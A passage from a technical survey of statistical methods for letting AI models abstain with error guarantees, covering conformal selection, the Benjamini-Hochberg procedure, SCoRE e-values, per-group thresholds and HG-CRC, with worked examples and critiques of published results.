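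√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 thresholds, this is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 with 10,000. They also prove that the worst-case excess for this selection rule grows in proportion to √(ln m/n), as long as ln m is at most n.

To apply their limit to the selective risk, we can add α to every contribution. An accepted wrong answer then contributes 1, an accepted correct answer 0 and a refusal α. The resulting rule is nearly the same as *LEC*'s, but requires the original contributions to add up to at most −(1 − α) instead of −1. We again have to divide the excess by the acceptance probability. With 10,000 examples, 100 thresholds and an acceptance rate of 60%, the selective risk is at most 13% for α = 0.10.

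For other losses, Aldirawi and colleagues remove the excess by lowering the target correspondingly. The strictest threshold must then have an expected loss below the lowered target. Refusing everything has an expected loss of exactly α, so it does not qualify, and the adjustment works only if we already know of a threshold with a lower expected loss. Without this condition, the adjustment would give a guarantee that the useless score shows to be impossible.

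Yu and Liu avoid the excess by allowing a failure probability δ. If no pair of thresholds passes, their algorithm reports that the target is infeasible.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A weaker claim is that the selective risk approaches or falls below the target as the calibration set grows. Lin and Dong (2026) make this claim for a modified version of *LEC* in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. Their version chooses a threshold only if every stricter threshold also passes, which prevents it from choosing an isolated threshold that passes by chance. They state that the guarantee does not hold at a fixed sample size.

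The theorem assumes independent draws. With enough data, the observed average contribution is close to its true value at all thresholds at once, so the expected contribution at the chosen threshold is at most zero in the limit. The resulting bound on the selective risk also assumes that the acceptance probability does not shrink towards zero.

That last assumption excludes the useless score. With that score, a method like *LEC* accepts a shrinking share of inputs as the calibration set grows, so the expected contribution approaches zero, but the selective risk stays at 20% at every sample size. A user whose system accepts very few inputs therefore cannot rely on an asymptotic guarantee, even if the calibration set is large.

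Lin and Dong tested their method on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, and MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. With a target error rate of 15%, they report an average error rate of 14.3% on CoQA, with 46.2% of questions accepted, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, with 58.7% accepted. They also report that *LEC* exceeded the target in 18% to 27% of random splits, compared with 7% to 14% for their own method.

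These results probably do not come from the method as printed. Its formula adds a safety margin that requires the contributions to total about −0.85 or less at every threshold, including the strictest. But at a target of 15%, the most confident answer contributes −0.15 at best, so the method would accept nothing unless at least six answers tied for the highest score. Ties are unlikely with the option probabilities used for MedMCQA.

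Another of Lin and Dong's comparisons is hard to explain. When they drop the requirement that every stricter threshold must pass, the remaining rule needs a total of about −0.85, while *LEC* needs −1. The two rules should accept almost the same answers, but they report average error rates of 16.4% and about 14.8% on CoQA.

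## Accepting answers from a batch with a bound on the share that are wrong

With a finite calibration set, no useful rule can guarantee P(wrong | accepted) ≤ α for a single answer. For a batch of answers, we can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows how to do this with any model. Jin and Candès designed the method, *conformal selection*, for shortlisting job applicants and drug candidates, but we can also use it to choose which of a model's answers to release.

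### A hypothesis test for each answer

Conformal selection runs a hypothesis test on each answer in the batch. The null hypothesis is "this answer is wrong", and rejecting it means accepting the answer. This null hypothesis is random, because a new question may get a right or a wrong answer, whereas in most statistical tests it is a fixed claim, such as that a drug has no effect.

The test compares the new answer's confidence with that of wrong calibration answers. If few of them were as confident, the new answer is probably not one of their kind. The conformal p-value is

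p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers at least as confident) / (n + 1),

where n counts all the calibration answers, right and wrong. In the running example, 16 of the 400 most confident answers are wrong, so a new answer ranking just after them has a p-value of 17/1,001, or 0.017. If the examples are exchangeable, the rank argument gives

P(the answer is wrong and p ≤ t) ≤ t.

Accepting every answer with p ≤ α therefore limits the joint error to α. Bai and Jin show that this is the same rule as conformal risk control.

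An ordinary p-value would satisfy P(p ≤ t | the answer is wrong) ≤ t, a stronger condition that this one does not meet. A quarter of the answers in the running example are wrong, so a wrong answer has a p-value of 0.10 or less about 40% of the time.

We can meet the stronger condition by dividing by the number of wrong calibration answers plus one, which gives a label-conditional p-value. Jin and Candès describe this version in an appendix, but their main method divides by n + 1, as do the methods in *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) and in Bai and Jin. The label-conditional version limits the false discovery rate for every pattern of right and wrong answers in the batch, even when all the answers are wrong. But it accepts fewer answers because its p-values are larger (four times as large in the running example).

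### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on six answers

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published their procedure for running many tests at once in 1995. For a batch of m answers, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the k-th lowest with the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and accept the k answers with the lowest p-values.

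Suppose six new questions arrive and we calibrate on the 1,000 questions of the running example, with α = 0.10.

| Answer | Wrong calibration answers at least as confident | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.005 | 0.017 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 0.031 | 0.033 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 0.056 | 0.050 | No |
| D | 63 | 0.064 | 0.067 | Yes |
| E | 120 | 0.121 | 0.083 | No |
| F | 200 | 0.201 | 0.100 | No |

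The largest k that passes is 4, so the procedure accepts A, B, C and D. It accepts C even though C's p-value is above its own limit, because accepting D as well lowers the expected share of wrong answers. Among six new answers, we expect about 6 × 0.064 = 0.38 to be wrong and at least as confident as D, which is 9.6% of the four accepted. If we stopped at C, we would expect about 0.34 wrong answers among three, or 11.2%.

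A Bonferroni correction would require p ≤ 0.10/6 and accept only A. With label-conditional p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept nothing, since even A's p-value would be 5/251, or 0.020.

The calibration set also has to be large enough for the batch. With n calibration answers, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the procedure can accept k answers from a batch of m only if k is at least m/(α(n + 1)). With 100 calibration answers, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.10, it accepts either at least 100 answers or none.

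### The guarantee, and why an empty selection counts as zero

Jin and Candès prove that

E[wrong accepted answers / max(accepted answers, 1)] ≤ α.

The expectation averages over both the calibration set and the batch. The theorem holds for independent draws. It also holds if no scores are tied and each new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, given the scores of the rest of the batch. The model and its confidence score can be arbitrarily bad.

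The "max" in the denominator sets the share to zero when the system accepts nothing. Gui and colleagues point out that selective risk corresponds instead to the *marginal false discovery rate*, which is the expected number of wrong accepted answers divided by the expected number accepted. If every answer is wrong, the marginal rate is 1 for any rule that sometimes accepts an answer, while the false discovery rate is the probability of accepting at least one. A rule can therefore meet a false discovery rate target of α in this case by accepting answers in at most a fraction α of batches.

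The same applies to the useless confidence score in the previous section, where 20% of answers are wrong whatever their score. The false discovery rate is 0.2 times the probability that the system accepts something. With α = 0.10, the system may therefore accept answers in up to half of all batches, and on average 20% of those answers will be wrong.

A user who looks only at batches with accepted answers thus has a weaker guarantee. If the system accepts at least one answer in a fraction P of batches, the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong in those batches can be as high as α/P. When P is close to 1, this bound is close to α.

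Jin and Candès tested the method on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, about 3% of which were active. They used 60% to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20% as the batch. The table shows averages over 100 random splits.

| Target | Inactive compounds among those accepted | Compounds accepted, of about 8,200 | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
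| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

By comparison, with prediction sets at 90% coverage, about 80% of the compounds whose set contained only "active" were inactive. Label-conditional p-values accepted 24.8 compounds at the 10% target, almost as many as the main method, because nearly all the calibration compounds were inactive, so the two methods' denominators were similar. On a small set of job applicants, label-conditional p-values found far fewer of the qualified candidates than the main method did.

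### Conformal Alignment

Gui and colleagues were the first to apply conformal selection to foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data. Their method, Conformal Alignment, keeps the model's single answer and decides whether to release it. Earlier conformal methods for language models output a set of candidate answers. When Gui and colleagues ran one of these methods on trivia questions from TriviaQA, over 40% of its sets contained at least four different answers, leaving the user to choose among them.

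The method trains a small model on part of the labelled data to predict whether an answer is correct, and uses that prediction as the confidence score. For question answering, Gui and colleagues used logistic regression on the language model's assessment of its answer and several measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers. They used the rest of the labelled data for calibration.

The experiments tested two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Each batch had 500 questions. Over 500 repetitions, the average share of released answers that were wrong stayed within the target at every level from 5% to 95%. With a target of 5% on TriviaQA, the method released about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. Overall, OPT was wrong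 about half the time and LLaMA-2 at most a quarter of the time.

Gui and colleagues also tried accepting an answer whenever the language model's estimate of its own probability of being correct was at least 1 − α. This rule exceeded the target error rate and still released fewer correct answers. Agreement between sampled answers, measured by shared words, predicted correctness much better than OPT's own probability estimates.

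A few hundred labelled questions were enough. When there were 500, 100 went to tuning the agreement measures, 250 to training the predictor and 150 to calibration. More data mainly made the results less variable.

Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write reports on chest X-rays. They counted a report as correct if an automatic labeller judged that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The error rate again followed the target, but the method released a smaller share of the correct reports than it had of the correct answers. They caution that the labeller can disagree with human experts, so the experiment would be worth repeating with human judgements.

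Later work extends conformal selection to other settings. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) handles requirements with several parts, whether a candidate must meet all of them or at least one. StratCP, the method in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik), selects patients for immediate clinical action in ophthalmology and neuro-oncology with a false discovery rate of at most 5%. For the remaining patients, it defers to a doctor and provides a prediction set, which is a short list of possibilities. Controlling the false discovery rate limits only the expected share of wrong answers, so *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) studies bounds on the actual share.

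### SCoRE: graded losses and e-values

A p-value works well when an answer is either right or wrong, because it limits the probability of an event, not the expected size of a loss. The size matters for a radiology report, which can contain one small mistake or several serious ones. In March 2026, Bai and Jin introduced Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values (SCoRE), which handles any loss between 0 and 1.

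An e-value is like the payout from a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payout is at most 1, so a payout of 20 is strong evidence against it. Under Bai and Jin's condition from the previous section, E[L × e] ≤ 1 for an unknown loss L, large e-values must be rare for answers with a high loss but can be common for answers with a low loss.

To construct such an e-value, we first assume that we know the new answer's loss. We choose a confidence cutoff by a rule that treats the new example and the n calibration examples alike, and add up the losses of all the examples that reach it. By exchangeability, the new example's expected share of this total is at most 1/(n + 1). We can therefore set e to (n + 1) divided by the total if the new answer reaches the cutoff, and to 0 otherwise. Since we don't know the loss, SCoRE calculates e for every possible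 loss from 0 to 1 and keeps the lowest value.

For a batch of m answers, SCoRE accepts the k answers with the highest e-values, for the largest k at which each of those e-values is at least m/(αk). An accepted answer with loss L adds L/k to the average loss of the accepted answers. Its e-value e is at least m/(αk), so L/k is at most αLe/m. The expected value of αLe/m is at most α/m, so summing over the m answers bounds the expected average loss by α. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another, which matters because they all use the same calibration data.

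With right-or-wrong answers, it is enough to calculate e for a loss of 1, and the method then accepts exactly the same answers as conformal selection. In the batch of six, the loosest suitable cutoff falls between D and E, with 65 wrong calibration answers above it. A to D each have an e-value of 1,001/66, or about 15.2, while E and F have e-values of 0. Accepting four answers requires each to have an e-value of at least 6/(0.10 × 4) = 15, so the method accepts A to D.

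### Total loss or loss per accepted answer

SCoRE can limit either of two quantities:

- marginal deployment risk = E[loss if accepted, 0 if refused]
- selective deployment risk = E[total loss of accepted answers / max(accepted answers, 1)]

When each answer is either right or wrong, these are the joint error and the false discovery rate. SCoRE limits the marginal deployment risk with the e-value rule from the previous section, which doesn't require a batch.

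In one of Bai and Jin's examples, a model ranks the possible diagnoses for each patient, and doctors test for them in order until they find the right one. The loss is the share of the list they have to work through. Suppose there are 20 possible diagnoses, 100 patients and α = 0.10. Limiting the marginal deployment risk keeps the expected total at 200 tests or fewer, which suits a laboratory with a fixed budget. But if the system accepts only 20 patients, those patients could need ten tests each. Limiting the selective deployment risk keeps the expected average at two or fewer tests per accepted patient, so it is the better choice if doctors should use the model only when it saves them work.

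The best confidence score can also differ between the two limits when some accepted answers are worth more than others. With large samples, the best score for the marginal risk ranks inputs by expected loss divided by expected reward. For the selective risk, the best score subtracts α from the expected loss and divides the difference by the expected reward, because accepting an answer with an expected loss below α allows riskier answers to be accepted within the limit.

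Bai and Jin tested SCoRE in three applications, each with 100 random splits:

| Application | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Estimated difficulty of making a compound, if it turns out to be inactive | Four data sets, one with 906 compounds |
| Intensive care | Squared error of the predicted length of stay | 1,000 patients for calibration and 1,000 for testing |
| Chest X-ray reports | Weighted count of missed and false findings | 100 reports for calibration and 200 for testing |

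On average, both risks stayed close to or below their targets in all three. The drug experiments included a shift between calibration and test compounds, which SCoRE corrected for by weighting the examples. Scores that took rewards into account made little difference, probably because they ranked the inputs in almost the same order as scores that didn't.

In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples, SCoRE accepted far more inputs than methods based on Hoeffding's inequality and similar bounds. The comparison favours SCoRE because those methods provide a stronger, high-probability guarantee.

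SCoRE's limit on the selective risk can be stricter than necessary for graded losses, because it is calculated using the least favourable value of the unknown loss. Bai and Jin therefore divide the e-values by a random number between 0 and 1. This can increase the number of accepted answers but never reduce it, and the guarantee still holds. As with smoothed p-values, however, two runs on the same data can give different results.

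### A batch or a fixed threshold

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the confidence scores of the whole batch before it can accept anything. This works for a hospital that processes a day's X-rays overnight, but a chatbot has to respond to each question as it arrives. If the chatbot treats every question as a batch of one, the guarantee covers only the joint error.

With a certified threshold, such as one from fixed-sequence testing, the system can decide on each answer immediately.

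| | Conformal selection | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needs before accepting an answer | Calibration answers and the scores of the whole batch | Calibration answers |
| Assumption | Exchangeability | Independent draws |
| What is at most α | Expected share of wrong answers among those accepted | Selective risk of the deployed threshold, except with probability δ |
| Accepted in the running example, of 1,000 | About 719 | Up to about 645 |

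The figure of 719 is for a batch of 1,000 questions, assuming its confidence scores have the same spread as the calibration set's. It matches the result for *LEC* because the two methods use nearly the same formula. Both compare the number of wrong calibration answers with the number of accepted answers, which *LEC* counts in the calibration set and conformal selection counts in the batch. Conformal selection has a valid proof because it bounds the false discovery rate, whereas *LEC* claims a bound on P(wrong | accepted).

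Conformal selection accepts more answers than a certified threshold because its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets and batches. An unlucky calibration set can therefore raise the error in every batch that uses it. The share of wrong answers also varies from batch to batch. If a system accepts ten answers and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least two are wrong in 26% of batches.

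COIN's scoring, which counts a split as zero if its error exceeds the target, therefore probably understates how many correct answers conformal alignment accepts.

Neither approach guarantees anything about an individual accepted answer. In the batch of six, the procedure accepts D only because it also accepts more reliable answers. If A had a p-value of 0.30 instead of 0.005, the procedure would refuse all six answers, although nothing about D would have changed.

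*A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) notes that a conformal p-value depends only on the calibration set and the new input, so a system can calculate it as soon as a question arrives. Only the Benjamini-Hochberg step has to wait for the full batch, and statisticians have developed online procedures that could replace it. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) develops a version in which the system can later accept an input it first passed over, but cannot withdraw an acceptance. Bai and Jin leave an online version of SCoRE to future work.

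## Error bounds for each group when the model may abstain

In the running example, we certified a threshold that accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. The error rate among those answers is 7% overall, but 3.75% on general questions and 20% on medical ones. The certificate limits only the overall rate, so the higher medical error rate does not violate it.

To see how abstention affects each group, we also need the answers that the system refused. Suppose the full set of questions divides as follows:

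| | Questions | Error when answering everything | Accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 700 | 18.6% | 480 (69%) | 3.75% |
| Medical | 300 | 40% | 120 (40%) | 20% |

Abstaining removes four fifths of the error rate on general questions but only half of it on medical ones.

### Why a stricter threshold can widen the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five data sets where a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model that predicts hair colour tends to do worst on blond men. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube to drain it. A model can learn to rely on the tube and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

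Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more. Accuracy on the worst group fell on CelebA and both rose and fell on three other data sets. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of the inputs, but accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold τ accepts right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of at most −τ. The table shows what happens in three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

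| Mean margin | Accuracy when answering everything | Accepted at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

The threshold improves accuracy in the top two rows but widens the gap between them from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the bottom row, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, so the threshold removes 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and decreases it otherwise. Their theorem does not cover skewed distributions, and on two data sets the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell.

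They also compared each classifier with a *group-agnostic reference*, which accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the running example, the threshold keeps 74.4% of all right answers and 16.8% of all wrong ones. If it kept those shares of the medical answers, their error rate would be about 13% instead of 20%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

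When Jones and colleagues instead trained models with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, abstaining consistently improved accuracy on the worst group, at a rate close to the reference's. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards. For numerical predictions, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) shows that every group's error falls as the system answers less if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the model's features already provide.

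### One certified threshold per group

If we have group labels for the calibration examples, we can leave the model alone and certify a threshold in each group separately. This is the Mondrian approach applied to selective risk. For independent draws, a valid method such as fixed-sequence testing then gives, for each group g,

P(selective risk in group g > α) ≤ δ.

If the bounds for all G groups must hold at once, we run each group's test at level δ/G, as in a union bound over thresholds.

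For five groups and δ = 0.05, each test uses δ/5 = 0.01. At α = 0.10, certifying every group then requires at least 44 accepted examples from each, with no errors among them, compared with 29 for a single group. With 50 groups the minimum is 66 per group, so dividing δ adds fairly few examples. A group's rarity increases the amount of labelled data needed by more. If a group makes up 2% of inputs and the system answers 30% of those, we need about 7,300 labelled examples on average to get 44 accepted ones from that group.

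The running example has two groups, so each test uses 0.025. Suppose two thresholds, fixed in advance, accept 560 general answers with 36 errors and 54 medical answers with one error. Both thresholds pass their tests. The system now gives 614 answers instead of 600, but it answers only 18% of medical questions, down from 40%.

Separate thresholds do not always increase the total. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, and 49% of the fields were correct. Gurram grouped the fields by how clearly each value matched a place in the document and set both α and δ to 0.10.

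| Method | Fields accepted |
|---|---|
| One threshold | 9.1% |
| Three thresholds, δ = 0.10 for each | 17.1% |
| Three thresholds, δ divided by three | 16.0% |

On an easier set of documents, where 67.6% of fields were correct, a single threshold accepted 28.0% and separate thresholds only 14.9%. Separate thresholds also lost their advantage on receipts with two weaker models, for which no method with a high-probability guarantee accepted more than 0.5%. The certificates are somewhat optimistic because the binomial calculation assumes that errors are independent, while errors on the same receipt tend to occur together. A rough correction lowered the 17.1% to 14.0%.

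Gurram also offers a proof of the false claim that, ignoring sampling error, separate thresholds accept at least as many inputs as one threshold when scores carry no information within a group. If two equally large groups have error rates of 5% and 15% and the limit is 10%, one threshold can accept every input, because the overall error rate is 10%, but separate thresholds must reject the entire less reliable group. A limit on each group's error rate is stricter than a limit on the overall rate because reliable groups can no longer offset unreliable ones.

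### Equal error bounds and equal acceptance rates

When every group has the same error limit, the model usually answers fewer questions from the groups on which it is weaker. By Kotte's formula for the minimum share of refusals, a 10% limit requires refusing at least 33% of the medical questions and 9.5% of the general ones, however good the confidence score is. With the thresholds above, the model refuses 82% of the medical questions and 20% of the general ones.

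We could instead require equal acceptance rates. If the system answered 80% of medical questions, as it does for general ones, at least a quarter of those answers would be wrong, because it can answer only 180 medical questions correctly. If it answered 18% of the questions in each group, it would meet both error limits but give only 126 general answers instead of 560, with no benefit to anyone asking a medical question.

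*A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) limits the expected share of wrong decisions to the same level in each protected group, and makes as few refusals as possible within that limit. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) controls the reject rate and *demographic parity*, meaning that each group gets the same share of positive decisions. Controlling the reject rate and demographic parity does not limit a group's error rate.

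The effect of an abstention depends on what happens next. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups, so people in those groups more often get a decision from a human who has not seen the model's prediction. This could be better or worse for them, depending on the human.

Refusal rates are sometimes similar across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. When the models withheld 20% of their predictions overall, they withheld between 16% and 23% in every quartile of student ability. But similar refusal rates do not imply similar error rates, and models that abstain when uncertain can still have very different error rates across groups. In an income-prediction task in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), the false-negative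 rates of white men and black women differed by 0.4 even with abstention.

### HG-CRC: falling back on a larger group

Some groups are too small to certify a threshold of their own. Salem and colleagues address this with Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control (HG-CRC), which arranges groups in a tree. All questions are at the top, subjects are below, and each subject divides into easy, medium and hard questions. Each group in the tree is called a node. The method works as follows:

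1. Divide δ by the number of nodes.
2. Start with the smallest groups. For each node, compute the Clopper-Pearson bound at 100 candidate thresholds and keep the loosest one that passes. If none passes, the node has no threshold.
3. Before calibrating a larger node, remove the calibration questions that the smaller nodes inside it would answer.
4. For a new question, try its smallest group first. If that node has no threshold, or the question does not pass it, try the next larger node. Abstain if no node accepts the question.

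Step 3 is necessary because a larger node receives only the questions its smaller nodes did not answer, and these tend to be harder. A threshold calibrated on the full group would be too lenient for them.

It also creates a statistical problem. In the *in-sample* version, which Salem and colleagues use in their experiments, the same calibration data determine which questions are left over and whether those questions pass. Their *split* version avoids this by using separate data for each level of the tree. On ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, splitting lowered the acceptance rate by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

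The in-sample version adds to δ, once for every node, an estimate of how often one extra calibration example would change a decision. This estimate averaged below 0.5%, but the worst case on ARC was 34%. With five nodes, that would put the permitted failure probability above 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The proof also has a gap, because a few changed decisions can raise an error rate from just below α to just above it, so the bound may fail more often than decisions change.

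Both versions test each of 100 thresholds at the node's full share of δ and keep the loosest one that passes. As with a single group, this can raise the failure probability above the stated level. Kotte avoids the problem with fixed-sequence testing.

### What the bound covers

Even with a valid search, HG-CRC would not bound each group's error rate. Salem and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the error rate among the leftover questions that each node answers. When a group's questions fall back to a larger node, the bound applies to all the questions that node answers together, not to that group's questions separately.

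For example, suppose the medical node answers 60 questions and gets three wrong, an error rate of 5%. The top node then answers 200 leftover questions:

| | Answers | Wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top node, general questions | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Top node, medical questions | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Top node, total | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| Medical questions at both nodes | 80 | 12 | 15% |

Both nodes are within the 10% limit, but 15% of the accepted medical answers are wrong. If the medical node had no threshold, all accepted medical answers would come from the top node, and 45% of them would be wrong. The fallback therefore gives the least protection to the groups that need it most. Salem and colleagues claim in their ethics statement that no group's error rate exceeds the limit, but this does not follow from the proposition. Abstaining instead of falling back would bound each group's error rate,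 but the model would then refuse every question from groups without a threshold.

### Results on ARC Challenge

Salem and colleagues tested three small open-weight models with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. Their data had no subject labels, so the main groups were easy, medium and hard questions, which they defined by the model's own confidence. Their baseline used a single threshold for all questions. They call it conformal risk control, but it is a Clopper-Pearson procedure like those described earlier.

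| Model | Method | Accepted | Error among accepted | Splits with test error above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HG-CRC | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HG-CRC | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HG-CRC | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

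The hierarchy causes most of the fall in acceptance, because easy questions can no longer offset hard ones. When δ was not divided among the five nodes, HG-CRC accepted 58.4% of questions with Qwen, and still no split exceeded 10%.

The last column measures the error rate over all accepted answers, so it does not show whether each group met the limit. The paper also reports a worst-group excess error of zero for HG-CRC, but this figure seems to treat all of ARC as one group. When Qwen answers everything, its overall error rate is 12.6%, and the reported worst-group excess of 2.6 points equals the overall excess.

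In a separate comparison by difficulty level, the error rate in the worst group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials with a single threshold, depending on the model and the mix of questions. With HG-CRC and an unchanged mix, the rate exceeded 10% in only 1.0% to 2.4% of trials. But a single threshold strict enough to match HG-CRC's acceptance rate did about equally well, also at 1.0% to 2.4%. Salem and colleagues conclude that most of HG-CRC's advantage comes from answering fewer questions. Its remaining practical advantage is that it finds a suitable acceptance rate automatically.

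The result of this comparison was almost inevitable because the groups are defined by confidence. A single threshold that accepts 47.8% of questions accepts the easy third, under half of the medium third and almost none of the hard third. Groups that mix confident and unconfident answers, such as medical questions, would better test whether separate thresholds help.

### Why one threshold exceeded the limit in 9–11% of splits

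These violation rates look too high for δ = 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute them to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which makes the Clopper-Pearson bound loose. But the bound is valid at any sample size, and a looser bound should produce fewer violations.

A better explanation is that Salem and colleagues measured the error rate on a test half as small as the calibration half. With Qwen, the single threshold accepts about 498 calibration questions, and the bound allows at most 38 errors among them, or 7.6%. The rule picks the loosest passing threshold, so the calibration error is usually close to this maximum. The test half differs from the calibration half by chance. By a normal approximation, its error rate exceeds 10% in about 8% or 9% of splits, even if the true selective risk is within the limit in many of them. For δ = 0.025, the same calculation gives about 5%,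 and Salem and colleagues report 5.4%.

Searching 100 thresholds probably adds to the violations, since a threshold can pass by luck. This may explain the difference between 8% or 9% and the observed 11%, but that difference is also small enough to be chance. Simulated data with a known true risk would distinguish between the two explanations.

### When the mix of groups changes

As with Mondrian prediction sets, the error limit for each group still holds if some groups become more common, provided that the questions within each group stay similar. The overall error rate then stays within the limit too. If all groups share a single threshold, the overall error rate may exceed the limit when the mix of groups changes. In the running example, it would rise from 7% to 11.9% if half of the accepted answers were medical instead of a fifth.

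Salem and colleagues tested this by calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raising the share of hard questions to 50% in the test data. They compared a single threshold for all questions with a separate threshold for each difficulty level, without HG-CRC's fallback. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence could exaggerate the effect, so they repeated the test using another model's confidence. The table shows how often the overall test error exceeded 10%.

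| Model | Own confidence: one threshold | Own confidence: separate | Other model's confidence: one threshold | Other model's confidence: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Separate thresholds do not help when the questions within a group change. When another model defined difficulty, a threshold calibrated on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. Under the old threshold, changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's error rate from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered it to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The same prompt change lowered the error rate for Llama and Gemma.

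Thresholds also transferred poorly between data sets. A threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, accepted 28.8% of ARC questions with Llama and none with the other two models. Calibrating on 50 ARC questions gave Llama about the same acceptance rate, and calibrating on 500 raised it to 70.4%. Certification was impossible with 25 questions, because it requires at least 29 even when the model answers all of them correctly.

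Other tests changed the calibration labels or the models' numerical precision. These tests probably did not use HG-CRC, because their baseline figures match those of the single threshold. Flipping 10% of the calibration labels at random cut Qwen's acceptance rate from 84.9% to 8.5%, because most flips made correct answers look wrong. When the models' weights were stored at 4 bits instead of 16, the average error stayed below 10%, but Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 29.4% to 5.8%.

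On MMLU-Pro itself, Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of questions, and a single threshold with a 10% error limit accepted none of their answers. Llama answered 9.1% of questions with a single threshold and about 2.7% with HG-CRC.

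## Abstention in language models

In multiple-choice tests such as ARC Challenge, an answer is right if it names the right option, and the model's probabilities for the options provide a confidence score. In free text, "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and a paragraph on how Australia chose its capital can all answer the same question correctly, so a judge has to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. The model also spreads its probability over these wordings, so the probability of any one of them doesn't measure the model's confidence in the content.

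The judge can be a person, a formula that counts shared words, or a language model. All the guarantees below assume the judge's verdicts are correct, so the choice of judge matters. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* reports that, in a hand check of 100 answers to scheduling puzzles, a standard measure of shared words misjudged 45, while a prompt asking the model to compare the answer with the reference misjudged 4.

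### Confidence scores for text

The score that takes the least computation is the *sequence likelihood*, the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. This score falls with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36, and two tokens with 0.70 each give 0.49, so the short answer ranks higher even though each of its tokens was less probable. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this effect but can hide a single doubtful word. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, a surname, has 0.20, the mean is still 0.91.

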